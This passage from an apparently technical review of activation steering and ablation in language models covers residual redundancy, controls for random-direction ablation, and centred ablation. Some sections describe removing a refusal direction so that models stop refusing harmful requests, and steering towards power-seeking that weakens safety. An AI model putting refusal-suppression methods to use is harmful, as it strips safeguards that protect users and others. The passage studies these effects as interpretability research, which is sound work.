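Simple geometry can produce this pattern. Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0), its effect equals the first coordinate, and two other families have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Removing the first direction leaves (0.64, −0.48), and removing the second leaves (0.64, 0.48), so 64% of the effect survives each time. Removing both leaves nothing, because together they span the plane, whereas adding the two separate losses would predict that 28% remains. When only one direction is removed, the other can still supply much of what was lost.

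Removing parts of the model itself one at a time can hide a dependence in a similar way. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a component works if either of two other components works, so disabling only one of those two changes nothing.

Some attention heads start to contribute only after others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies these backup heads in GPT-2-small, where the heads that work out which person a sentence refers to are well documented. In the intact model, a dormant backup head can look the same as an irrelevant one. The researchers therefore removed the primary heads first, then ranked the remaining heads by how much more damage removing each one did than in the intact model. This identified the known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that scored heads in the intact model.

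Removing a component from a steering vector leaves the model itself intact, so it cannot activate a backup in this way. In Kocielnik and colleagues' joint removals, the redundancy is in the vectors or in how the model responds to them. We also can't tell from the 7% what the families share. It could be a disposition towards risk or something more ordinary, such as writing in the first person as a bold character.

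### The same removals from the activations

Kocielnik and colleagues then removed the same families from the models' activations while steering with the unaltered vectors. They used a separate set of directions for each layer because the fitted directions change from layer to layer. Versions of the same direction fitted two layers apart typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, and those fitted eight layers apart were little more similar than chance.

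The table shows the average retention when they removed other families that move the same outcome, one at a time.

| Effect | Removed from the steering vector | Removed from the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions on behaviour | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices on behaviour | 92% | 40% |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker on self-report | 72% | 38% |
| Big Five profiles on self-report | 76% | 32% |

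Removing the directions from the activations reduced the effect more every time than removing them from the steering vector. One reason is that it also removes anything that later layers add along those directions in response to the steering. But an effect can depend on a direction even if steering never changes the activations along it. Suppose a later layer multiplies two quantities, x and y. Steering raises x from 1 to 3 while y stays at 2, so the product rises from 2 to 6. Removing y makes the product 0 with or without steering, so the effect disappears even though steering never changed y.

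Something similar seems to have happened with the trait descriptions. Removing the task-instruction directions from the activations reduced their effect on self-report by 58% to 77%. Yet the change that the trait vectors caused in the residual stream overlapped with those directions only slightly more than expected by chance.

A loss after removal from the activations therefore shows only that the computation depends on those directions for some purpose, which may be unrelated to risk. Removing the choice directions from the activations also affected self-report, where task instructions retained only 29% of their effect. The researchers report this dependence without interpreting it, but it counts against a complete separation of self-report and behaviour.

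To account for general damage, the researchers compared each removal with the removal of a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. On the personality questionnaire, steering kept 94% to 117% of its effect after random removals, so the losses there were mostly specific to the chosen directions. However, the random removal did as much damage in 6 of 42 cases. On the risk questionnaire, neither kind of removal typically weakened steering, so the evidence that steering depends on the chosen directions comes mainly from the personality questionnaire.

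### Why the largest collapse is the hardest to interpret

Removing the twelve shortcut directions from the activations during the questionnaires had the largest effect, reducing median retention to −11%, while removing twelve random directions left it at 99%. This does not establish that every self-report vector works through the same few features, or that these features carry the model's attitude to risk.

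Kocielnik and colleagues don't draw this conclusion because the same removal also changed the models' answers without steering. The twelve directions include ones for numerals, the rating format and agreement with questionnaire items, which a model may need to answer a questionnaire. The random control shows that the damage is specific to these directions, but not whether they matter because they carry information about risk or because they help the model turn any attitude into a number.

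A removal can shift the unsteered answers without distorting retention. Suppose positive steering gives a score of 3 and negative steering gives 1, a swing of 2. If the removal lowers every score by 5, the scores become −2 and −4, and the swing is still 2. But if the removal disconnects the answer from whatever the steering changed, both scores might be −5, and the swing would be 0. This second kind of damage also shifts the unsteered answers, and it would explain the collapse without any shared representation of risk.

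### Combining the two kinds of vector

If self-report and behaviour have separate directions, it should be possible to move them independently. The researchers tested this by adding together a vector that moves behaviour and a vector that moves self-report, then reversing the sign of the self-report vector.

If self-report and behaviour depended on a single shared direction, this reversal could not separate them. Adding some of that direction and subtracting some would leave a net amount, positive or negative, and both would rise or fall together. In the experiment, they moved in opposite directions in 8.5% of cases when the signs matched and in 77.4% when the researchers reversed one sign. The second figure ranged from 69% to 89% across the four models.

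The researchers excluded the quarter of cases in which the self-report vector did not raise the questionnaire score to begin with. Including them changes the figures to 13.0% and 70.5%, so the exclusion does not explain the result.

Self-report and behaviour remained partly coupled, and they were harder to separate when the behaviour vector also moved self-report slightly on its own. Removing the five self-report directions from the behaviour vectors before combining them made almost no difference, and the behaviour vectors retained about 80% of this side effect. Most of the side effect must therefore come from components outside the removed subspace. The formula is only guaranteed to remove directions that the researchers fitted, so even when a vector retains most of its effect, that effect may still depend on other components involved in the same outcome.

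### What a vector that moves both would show

Kocielnik and colleagues studied one trait in four fairly small models, and in each game the model stated a single number in advance. An agent that works through many steps and changes its plan as it sees the results might behave differently.

They also argue that although their list of shortcuts is incomplete, any shortcut they missed would make the separation look weaker than it is. This holds for task instructions, whose remaining effect on behaviour might shrink further, but not for the choice vectors. If a missed shortcut accounts for much of the 74% that those vectors retained, the behavioural half of the double dissociation is less about risk than it appears.

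Other researchers have found vectors that do change both a model's choices and its self-descriptions. In *Interim research report: Mechanisms of awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on fewer than 300 multiple-choice questions so that it always picked the risky option or always the safe one. The model's descriptions of its own attitude to risk then matched its training, although the training data contained no self-descriptions. When the researchers trained only a single layer, it learned to add almost the same vector to every token. Scaled versions of this vector shifted choices and self-descriptions at roughly the same layers. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that simple steering vectors can closely approximate this kind of self-awareness, but describes it as confined to particular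 domains.

The Gemma questions about self-description resembled the training questions because they also had a risky and a safe answer, and the researchers acknowledged that a less similar setting would be a better test. Training may also strengthen a connection that was weak before. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest this explanation for similar results from earlier fine-tuning.

In their experiments with combined vectors, the sum of two nearly perpendicular vectors moved self-report and behaviour together in 91% of cases when the signs matched. Another possibility is that a trained vector is a sum of this kind, with one part that changes choices and another that changes self-description. Researchers could test this by removing the directions for trait descriptions from the trained vector. If the model still chose the risky options but no longer described itself as a risk-taker, training would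 have produced two separate components at once.

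## Splitting a steering vector into its wanted and unwanted effects

Steering a model towards one trait often has unwanted effects, such as making it worse at mathematics or less likely to refuse harmful requests. If the wanted and unwanted effects come from different components of the steering vector, researchers could remove the harmful component and keep the useful one. Kocielnik and colleagues removed shortcut directions from their vectors and tested what was left. Researchers can also apply the removed part alone to see what it does.

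### Steering that leaves attention in place

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, tested both parts of vectors that act on attention. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token it can read from. The dot product of the query with each key gives that token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%. Adding a steering vector r to the query at strength λ changes the score of a token with key k by

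λ(r·k)/√d,

where d is the number of entries in each vector. If every score rises by the same amount, the shares stay the same, so steering affects attention only through differences between keys.

On ordinary tasks, most of an attention head's attention goes to a few tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail, and suspected that steering does damage by moving attention from the focus tokens to the tail. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards power-seeking on 100 GSM8K problems, its accuracy fell from 75% to 53%, and 11% of its answers included a false claim that the problem left out some information, such as the price of a pizza.

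Their method, key-orthogonal projection, uses 4,000 examples of ordinary tasks to find the main directions along which the keys of focus tokens differ from those of tail tokens. It removes these directions from the steering vector in the 20% of heads where the vector most disturbs the balance of attention between the two groups. The rest of the vector can still shift attention among the focus tokens or among the tail tokens. With this change, false claims of missing information fell to 1% and accuracy rose to 70%. The power-seeking score fell only from 2.50 to 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 4. Without steering, it was 1.15.

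This depended on removing the right directions. Removing the main directions along which keys vary for any reason almost eliminated steering, even when those directions accounted for only 20% of the variation.

To find out what each part does, Luo and colleagues steered Llama towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA, intervening only on the 20% of heads most at risk. They measured utility as the average accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model chooses sensible continuations. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which at least a tenth of a head's attention moved from the focus tokens to the tail.

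| Vector applied | Change in TruthfulQA score | Change in utility | Large loss of focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | +8.4 | −29.1 | 48.2% |
| Retained part | +7.4 | −6.0 | 11.8% |
| Removed part | +1.7 | −18.4 | 33.4% |
| Removed part, lengthened to match the retained part | +6.2 | −44.7 | 56.5% |

The retained part produced most of the benefit, and the removed part caused most of the damage. The more often attention moved away from the focus tokens, the more utility fell, as the researchers' explanation predicts.

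### Two parts that do not add up to the whole

The two parts' separate gains on TruthfulQA add up to 7.4 + 1.7 = 9.1 points, but the full vector gained only 8.4. Their separate utility losses add up to 6.0 + 18.4 = 24.4 points, but the full vector lost 29.1. Luo and colleagues attribute 21% of the full utility loss to the retained part and 63% to the removed part. The remaining 16% arises only when both parts are present.

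The size of a part's contribution therefore depends on how one measures it. Adding the removed part to the unsteered model causes a loss of 18.4 points, which is 63% of the full loss. Taking it out of the full vector reduces the loss from 29.1 points to 6.0, a difference of 23.1 points, or 79%. Similarly, if a vector retains 21% of an effect after a removal, the removed part does not necessarily produce the other 79% by itself.

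In query steering, the changes in the scores add up exactly because the formula is linear in r, but the changes in attention shares don't, because softmax is nonlinear. Suppose a head gives its focus tokens 88% of its attention, so their combined score is 2 units above the tail's. One part of a vector lowers this gap by 1 unit and another lowers it by 2. Applied separately, they reduce the focus tokens' share to 73% and 50%, losses of 15 and 38 points, which sum to 53. Applied together, they reduce it to 27%, a loss of 61 points. If the head had started with a gap of 0 and a share of 50%, the separate losses would be 23 and 38 points, which sum to 61, but the joint loss would be only 45. The sum of the separate losses can therefore underestimate or overestimate the joint loss, depending on the head's initial gap.

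Later layers and the scoring of answers are not linear either, so the separate effects would be unlikely to add up exactly in any steering experiment. The size of the mismatch in this one is uncertain because each GSM8K score comes from a sample of 100 questions, with a standard error of up to 5 points, and the 0.7-point excess on TruthfulQA could easily be noise.

### Giving the removed part the same length

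The removed part may have had little effect on TruthfulQA because it was short. The removed and retained parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the full vector. If the retained part has 96% of the full length, the removed part has 28%, and we could learn little from a weak effect about what a longer vector in the same direction would do.

Luo and colleagues therefore scaled the removed part up to the length of the retained part. Its gain on TruthfulQA rose from 1.7 to 6.2 points, about three quarters of the full vector's gain. The removed directions can evidently steer the model towards truthful answers, but the original vector contained too little of them to have much effect.

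At equal length, the two parts still differ in how much they reduce utility. Steering with the lengthened part reduced it by 44.7 points, or about 7 for every point gained on TruthfulQA, while the retained part reduced it by less than 1. This comparison is better evidence that the directions differ in kind than the original shares are.

The researchers also checked whether the retained part did less damage only because it was slightly shorter than the full vector. With all the heads steered, the full vectors gave a TruthfulQA score of 65.6 and a utility of 29.3. Shortening the vectors in the risky heads to the retained length, without changing their direction, raised utility to 36.4. Removing the harmful directions raised it to 62.6, with almost the same TruthfulQA score as shortening (64.1 and 64.5). The shorter length therefore explains only about 7 of the 33 points of utility recovered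 by removing the harmful directions.

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so some researchers match controls by their effect on the model's outputs rather than by length. Luo and colleagues also tested the separate parts on only one behaviour, in one model and at one strength.

### Learning which component weakens refusal

Luo and colleagues could calculate which directions to remove because they had a theory of how the damage occurs. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, had no such formula for the loss of safety, so they trained a direction to remove. They steered three models towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. For each steering vector v, they looked for a unit vector r, removed the component of v along it and restored the original length. Training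 starts from a random r and adjusts it to minimise

L_safety + λₑ(L_effect − εₑ) + λ_f(L_refusal − ε_f).

L_safety rises when words typical of refusals, such as "cannot", become less likely on harmful requests than in the unsteered model. L_effect measures how much the model's answers differ from those under the original vector on prompts that bring out the intended behaviour. L_refusal rises when refusal words become more likely on harmless requests. The tolerances εₑ and ε_f limit L_effect and L_refusal. The weight λ on each limit grows while the model exceeds that limit and shrinks while the model stays within it, so the researchers do not have to set it by hand.

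They scored safety as the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged over the three behaviours and seven kinds of attack, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

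Removing the learned direction restored safety much better than removing the usual difference-in-means refusal direction. With the learned direction removed, the vectors had on average 105% of their original intended effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose by at most half a point compared with the original vectors. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by up to 4.2 points, partly because some original vectors had pushed them below the unsteered rate, and ended at most 3.2 points above that rate.

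Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm comes largely from a separable component of the vector. Their results are useful in practice but don't quite establish this. Removing only a harmful component should have returned the safety scores to the unsteered level. In both Qwen models the scores improved beyond that level, so the new vectors made unsafe answers less common than they were without steering.

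The procedure is much more flexible than ordinary removal because choosing r freely and restoring the length can turn v into any vector of the same length less than 90° away. Suppose v = (3, −1), where the first coordinate drives the behaviour and the second drives refusal. Removing the component along (0, 1) leaves (3, 0), which has no effect on refusal. Removing the component along (0.28, −0.96) and restoring the length gives about (3.04, 0.89), which keeps the behaviour and strengthens refusal. Training can therefore find a new vector with better side effects even if the old one had no distinct harmful part.

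The training result also depends on the limits. For corrigibility in Llama, the original vector raised the behaviour score by 1.68 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the repaired vector raised it by 1.75. Without the limit on L_effect, the repaired vector lowered the score by 1.34. Without the limit on L_refusal, refusals of harmless requests rose by 13.2 points. The learned direction is thus the best compromise between several goals, and it changes when those goals change. Applying the removed part alone, first at its original length and then at full length, would test more directly whether it weakens safety without producing the behaviour.

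A transfer test gives better evidence of a common harmful component. The directions learned for the three behaviours resembled one another, with cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged them and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that was not used in training. The original vector raised the unsafe-answer score of Qwen2.5-7B by 10.6 points, and the edited vector raised it by 4.7. They fixed the averaged direction before this test, so the improvement cannot come from fitting a direction to the sycophancy vector. Removing a direction learned specifically for that vector brought the score 5.5 points below the unsteered level, so the averaged direction captures only part of what the full procedure changes.

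This test is weak evidence of whether the intended behaviour survived, because the original sycophancy vector raised the behaviour score by only 0.047 points. After the removal, the increase was 0.189 points, which would give a retention of about 400%.

### A component for what the model is about to do

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) also removed a direction fitted in advance, but to explain why some vectors work. To make a model mention dogs, for example, one can build a vector from finished answers about dogs or from the model's state just before it answers. They compared such choices in three models. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded in 47.6% of cases, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over finished answers and 42.6% for vectors averaged over the prompt and answer together.

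Ye and colleagues suggest that steering depends on what a model is about to do rather than on what the text already contains. Vectors taken from answers can still work because a model partway through a cheerful answer is also about to continue it cheerfully. To test this, they fitted an "execution" direction for each behaviour from the model's states just before the behaviour appears, then removed that direction from the answer-based vectors.

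For vectors from prompts and answers together, success fell from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma-2-9B, from 23.1% to 14.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 52.7% to 33.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, which are losses of 8 to 22 points. Vectors from answers alone lost only 3 to 7 points, but their success rates were lower to begin with. The relative losses were closer, at 35% to 41% with the prompt and 26% to 36% without it.

The researchers tried many strengths for each kind of vector and reported the best result. If they also did this after the removal, a higher strength could have made up for the vectors' lost length, as rescaling would.

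It is less clear that the direction represents execution. The direction for dogs comes from states in which the model is about to mention a dog, so it probably also represents the topic of dogs. Removing it could weaken the vector just by removing that topic. One could check by instead removing a direction fitted to text that has already mentioned dogs, and seeing whether success falls as far.

An experiment with tasks such as giving the opposite of a word provides some independent support. Vectors taken from completed answers steered much less reliably than vectors taken just before the answer. The answers in these tasks vary, so they share no topic, and a model that has written "small" in reply to "big" has finished the task.

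### What three emotions share

Unwanted effects can also come from something several steering vectors share. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) steered Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time, towards four emotions. Each vector was the difference in means between recordings of one emotion and neutral speech. A classifier rated the speech produced with the angry vector as more happy (0.33) than angry (0.18), and the speech produced with the surprise vector as mostly happy.

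The angry, happy and surprise vectors pointed in similar directions. Kuli computed the single direction that best fits all four vectors, removed some or all of each vector's component along it, and rescaled each vector to the same length before adding it to the model. The table shows the classifier's score for the intended emotion.

| Shared component kept | Angry | Happy | Surprise | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
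| 100% | 0.184 | 0.503 | 0.139 | 0.647 |
| 50% | 0.288 | 0.510 | 0.044 | 0.644 |
| 25% | 0.119 | 0.534 | 0.043 | 0.658 |
| 0% | 0.016 | 0.205 | 0.031 | 0.701 |

Removing half of the shared component made the speech angrier and lowered its happy score from 0.33 to 0.16. Removing the whole component nearly eliminated the anger. Kuli describes the final anger score of 0.016 as below the unsteered rate, but the unsteered score was 0.001, so a small effect remained. The vectors were equally long, so a shorter vector can't explain the drop in anger.

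The angry vector therefore needs the shared component to work, even though that component also contributes to its confusion with happiness. Rescaling helps explain why removing half of the shared component could improve the result. Suppose the angry vector is 0.90 along the shared direction and 0.44 along a direction specific to anger. Halving the shared part and restoring the vector's original length gives about 0.72 and 0.70, so the specific part grows by 60%. Removing the rest of the shared part leaves only the specific part, which apparently cannot produce angry speech alone. No setting helped for surprise.

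The sad vector served as an internal control because it contained little of the shared component. At one of the three layers where Kuli added the vectors, its cosine similarity with the shared direction was 0.245, compared with 0.89 to 0.94 for the other three vectors. Fully removing the shared component at that layer left 97% of the sad vector's length, but only 34% to 46% of the others'. Kuli processed all four vectors in the same way and tested them with the same sentences and classifier. If the subtraction, the rescaling or the classifier had been faulty, the sad score should have fallen too, but it rose slightly.

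Kuli argues that the change in the angry score cannot be a general effect of changing the vectors. The sad vector is not evidence for this, because the removal hardly changed it. After rescaling, it had turned by about 14°, while the other three had turned by 63° to 70°. Turning any steering vector that far might ruin it. A closer comparison would remove from the sad vector a direction that overlaps with it as strongly as the shared direction overlaps with the angry vector.

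## Controls on the intervention: what else could explain a change

The usual control in ablation experiments is to remove a random direction from the activations. This often changes too little to be a fair comparison, like the removal from Kuli's sad vector.

### How little a random direction removes

Removing a unit vector u from an activation x takes away (x·u)² of its squared length. In a space of d dimensions, the amounts for any d perpendicular unit vectors add up to |x|², the whole squared length. A random direction is equally likely to point anywhere, so on average it accounts for an equal share:

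E[(x·u)²] = |x|²/d.

In a model with d = 4,096, this is 0.024% of the squared length, so the activations stay almost exactly as they were.

Ablating a fitted direction can remove far more of an activation than ablating a random one. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, measured the cosine similarity between Llama-3.2-3B's last-layer activations and a difference-in-means refusal direction. It averaged −0.28 for ordinary requests and 0.32 for harmful ones, so ablating this direction removes roughly 8% to 10% of the activations' squared length, a few hundred times as much as ablating a random direction would.

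If removing the fitted direction changes a behaviour and removing a random direction does not, the behaviour may depend on the fitted direction specifically. But the fitted direction may also make up a large part of the activation, and removing another component that large might have had the same effect.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) illustrates the problem. Llama-3.3-70B often asks a clarifying question instead of answering when a request conflicts mildly with the values it was trained on, such as a request for an unkind message. Jalal-Kamali calls this derailing, and it happened on 42 of 100 such requests. Jalal-Kamali used half of the requests to fit a direction at layer 40 by difference in means, removed it at all 80 layers while the model responded to the other half, then repeated the test with the halves swapped.

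| Test | Derailed with no removal | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Removing the random direction hardly affected derailing, but it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers. Jalal-Kamali takes this as evidence that the random removal was a real intervention. The changed wording shows that the removal affected the output, but not that it disturbed the model as much as the fitted removal, which changed every answer. The model always chose the most likely next token, so a tiny change could reverse a near-tie between two words and alter everything after it. With d = 8,192, the random removal took away only about 0.012% of the squared length.

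The steering results are better evidence against general damage. Adding the direction at layer 40 raised derailing from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered derailing to 0%. Damage should not depend on the sign in this way. The vector at those settings was about as long as the activation, but adding one a quarter as long still raised the rate to 50%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 16%.

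### Matching the size of a removal

When researchers remove several directions, they often compare the result with removing a random subspace of the same dimension, as Kocielnik and colleagues did. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used this control when removing a persona subspace at three layers during fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that a random subspace of k dimensions carries a share of only about k/d, much less than the persona subspace, and that they did not run a control matched on this share. They also repeated the training three times with a single random subspace, so the repeats measure variation in training but not variation between random subspaces.

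Removing more random directions could match the share of squared length that the fitted direction carries, but it would also remove more dimensions. For example, removing 8% of the squared length when d = 4,096 would take about 328 random directions. Matching both the share and the number of dimensions requires directions along which ordinary activations are large. *SteerCheck* (2026) builds roughly this kind of control for steering by randomly mixing the eight directions along which activations vary most. For ablation, a researcher could draw many such mixtures and keep those that carry the same share as the fitted direction.

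Removing other high-variance directions would be a demanding control, because they probably carry meaningful information, such as topic or format. If removing them left the behaviour intact and removing the fitted direction did not, the size of the removal could not explain the difference. If both removals eliminated the behaviour, the result would be ambiguous, because the control might have removed something the behaviour needs.

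Adding a random vector can have the opposite problem and disturb the model too much. Ordinary activations occupy a limited region of the space, and a random vector points almost entirely out of it. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of suppressing personal information in model outputs, instead uses directions from a sparse autoencoder as controls. For each feature tested, the researchers sampled 20 other features from the same autoencoder and added their directions at the same positions and with the same length. These directions should take the model to less unusual states than random vectors do.

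### Three controls for steering

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared three kinds of control for difference-in-means steering vectors in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The vectors targeted seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility. Raj fixed the layer and strength of each vector on separate data, which gave 109 settings, and tested each setting against 20 control directions of each kind. On average, the steering vectors shifted the probability of choosing an answer that shows the behaviour over one that does not by 0.124 in the intended direction (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144).

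The last column of the table gives the share of settings in which the fitted vector's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls.

| Control | Average gain | Settings in which the fitted vector exceeded the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Same examples with shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random directions with the same effect on unrelated outputs | 0.003 | 84% |

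Raj shuffled the labels by reversing each example pair's difference with probability one half before averaging. This keeps the examples and the fitting procedure the same but should cancel out the behaviour. The shuffled vectors' average gain was near zero, yet the fitted vectors beat this control less often than the other controls, probably because shuffled vectors can still point partly along the original direction. *SteerCheck* also warns about this overlap.

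Suppose each of 100 pairs contributes 3 units along the behaviour direction and 4 units in a direction specific to that pair. The normal average keeps the 3 units and shrinks the pair-specific part to about 4/√100 = 0.4. Randomly flipping the signs of the pairs also shrinks the behaviour part, to about 3/√100 = 0.3. The shuffled vector then has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 in magnitude with the behaviour direction, and rescaling it to full length restores much of its effect. It points the wrong way half the time, so the average effect over many shuffles is close to zero even though single shuffles can steer strongly. Using more pairs would not reduce the similarity, because both parts shrink at the same rate.

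The third control matches the vectors on how much they disturb the model's outputs, because vectors of equal length can differ greatly in this respect. Raj used 48 prompts about the other six behaviours to measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering, then adjusted the strength of each random direction until its divergence was within 10% of the fitted vector's. This succeeded in about 95% of attempts, but only 82% for Mistral. The fitted vectors still had far larger gains than the matched random directions, so disrupting the model's outputs in general does not explain their effect.

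Averages near zero can hide damage to the model, because the settings include steering both towards and against each behaviour. A vector that only damages the model would push its choices towards 50%. If damage lowers the probability of a sycophantic answer from 80% to 60%, this counts as a loss of 0.2 when the aim is more sycophancy and a gain of 0.2 when the aim is less, so the two cancel in the average. The last column avoids this cancellation because it compares the fitted vector with its controls within each setting.

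Raj tested only added vectors. Removing a direction involves no strength to adjust, so a researcher would instead have to search for control directions whose removal changes unrelated outputs by the same amount.

### Correlated directions

A direction can pass all of these controls and still represent something that only accompanies the behaviour. Jalal-Kamali trained a classifier on the activations of a much smaller Llama model, which had not written any of the answers, to predict which requests would derail the large one. It reached an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.87 for a classifier trained on the large model's own activations and 0.5 for guessing. Jalal-Kamali attributes the smaller model's result to the wording of the requests, since those that derail the large model tend to be more ambiguous. The fitted direction might therefore partly represent ambiguity, and removing it might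 stop the model from noticing that a request is unclear.

To test this, one could compare it with a direction fitted to ambiguity in unrelated questions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) fitted directions for three cases in which a model should decline to answer, namely ambiguous questions, questions about things the model cannot know, and harmful requests. Steering Qwen3-4B with any one of them also changed how often it declined in the other two cases, so the three directions share a component. Random vectors had no effect, so an experiment that compared only one of the directions with random vectors would have made that direction look specific to its own case.

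The best time to deal with unwanted correlations is before fitting a direction. Itai and colleagues used pairs of questions that differ in a single phrase. For example, they paired a question about when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out with the same question without the year, which is ambiguous because several films share the title. Directions from these pairs had larger effects than equally long directions from separately collected sets of questions. One likely reason is that less of their length comes from irrelevant differences between the questions. However, the test questions came from the same kind of matched pairs, which may have favoured these directions.

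A direction for a different task can also serve as a control. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer showed what to do, then added a vector for the task. They scored the result on a scale where 0 meant no improvement and 1 meant as much improvement as copying in activations from a prompt with correct examples, at the layer where they added the vector and every later one.

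When Llama's task was translation into Spanish, the task's own vector scored 0.82, and four comparison vectors of the same length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. When Qwen's task was putting verbs into the past tense, the task's own vector scored 0.54 and a random one scored 0.18, but the other three comparison vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Two of these three were built from the same task, so their high scores are unsurprising, but the third was the vector for a different task. With only the random control, the researchers could have concluded that Qwen's response was specific to the past-tense vector.

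*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests whether the letter of the answer could explain a steering effect. When a multiple-choice question kept its original letters, steering had an effect 4.9 times the standard deviation of the effects of random vectors. When the researchers reversed the letters, the effect fell to about 0. If the vector had acted only on the meaning of the answers, the effect should have stayed near 4.9, and if it had acted only on the letters, the effect should have changed to about −4.9. The result suggests that the vector acted on both and that the two effects cancelled. Comparing the vector with random ones did not reveal this problem, which could also affect the questionnaires and two-choice tests common in work on personas.

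### Unnatural internal states

Interventions can also work by putting a model into a state it would never reach on its own. The vectors that Shih and colleagues used were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between the activations for shuffled and correct examples. When they shortened the vectors to the length of that difference, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.017. Copying in the activation from the correct prompt at that one layer also did almost nothing. So, at least at the layer they tested, steering changed the answers without recreating the model's normal state when it does the task.

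The same researchers got better evidence from models they trained to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They edited the activations at one written state to flip this bit without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the flipped bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% when they edited a random subspace of the same size. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so later computation was using the edited value in the normal way.

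A similar test is possible for a persona. In the Columbia Card Task, cautious and bold players should both turn over fewer cards when more of them are loss cards. If a steered model turns over 25 cards however many are loss cards, the vector is pushing it towards that number and has probably not changed its attitude to risk.

### When zero is not a neutral value

Ablating a direction or an attention head can also create unnatural states, because setting a component to zero is neutral only if the component is normally about zero. Dang and Ngo studied this problem for directions removed from the last layer's output, where the activations all share a large common part. Suppose ordinary activations average (10, 0) and activations with some behaviour average (13, 4). The difference in means is (3, 4), so the unit vector along it is u = (0.6, 0.8). The average ordinary activation has a component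 of 6 along u, although it shows none of the behaviour. Removing that component leaves (6.4, −4.8), which is far from ordinary activations.

Centred ablation first removes the common part from the direction. If m is the unit vector along the ordinary average, the new direction is u − (u·m)m, rescaled to length one. In the example it is (0, 1). An alternative, from earlier work by other researchers, keeps u but removes only the excess over the ordinary average c:

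x′ = x − (x·u − c)u.

The table applies each method to three activations, with c = 6.

| Activation | Ordinary removal | Centred ablation | Removal of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), ordinary average | (6.4, −4.8) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| (13, 4), average with the behaviour | (6.4, −4.8) | (13, 0) | (10, 0) |
| (15, 0), ordinary but longer | (9.6, −7.2) | (15, 0) | (13.2, −2.4) |

Both corrections protect the average ordinary activation, but only centred ablation protects the longer one. When the behaviour was present, centred ablation leaves (13, 0) instead of (10, 0). This difference is harmless at the last layer because the model rescales both vectors to the same length before it predicts a word.

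In tests on eight models, ordinary removal failed in two ways, and centred ablation mostly corrected both. Gemma-2-9B fell into repetition on half of the harmful requests after ordinary removal and on 1% after centred ablation. Llama-3.2-3B still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal after ordinary removal, and 19% after centred ablation. In the four models whose refusal direction overlapped most with the common part, centred ablation also left 12 to 40 percentage points more of the ordinary answers largely unchanged. Removing the excess suppressed refusal more strongly in some models, but in three of them it rewrote 39 to 46 points more of the ordinary answers than centred ablation, as one would expect from the third row of the example.

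If ablating a persona direction harms unrelated abilities, the persona may share something with those abilities, or the ablation may have removed a constant that every activation contains. Repeating the ablation with a centred direction can help distinguish these explanations. However, Dang and Ngo's mathematics is exact only at the last layer, and most persona experiments intervene earlier.

Their method was also much less effective for emotions than for refusal. Fully removing the directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear changed a judge's ratings by about 3 points on average. At three times that strength, centred ablation removed 60% of the words associated with the emotion, but the rating fell by only 19 points. They suggest that refusal depends on a few tokens, whereas emotion is expressed throughout a text. Personas are probably more like emotions, so failing to remove one at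 the last layer is only weak evidence that earlier layers don't represent it along a direction.

### Compensation by other parts of the model

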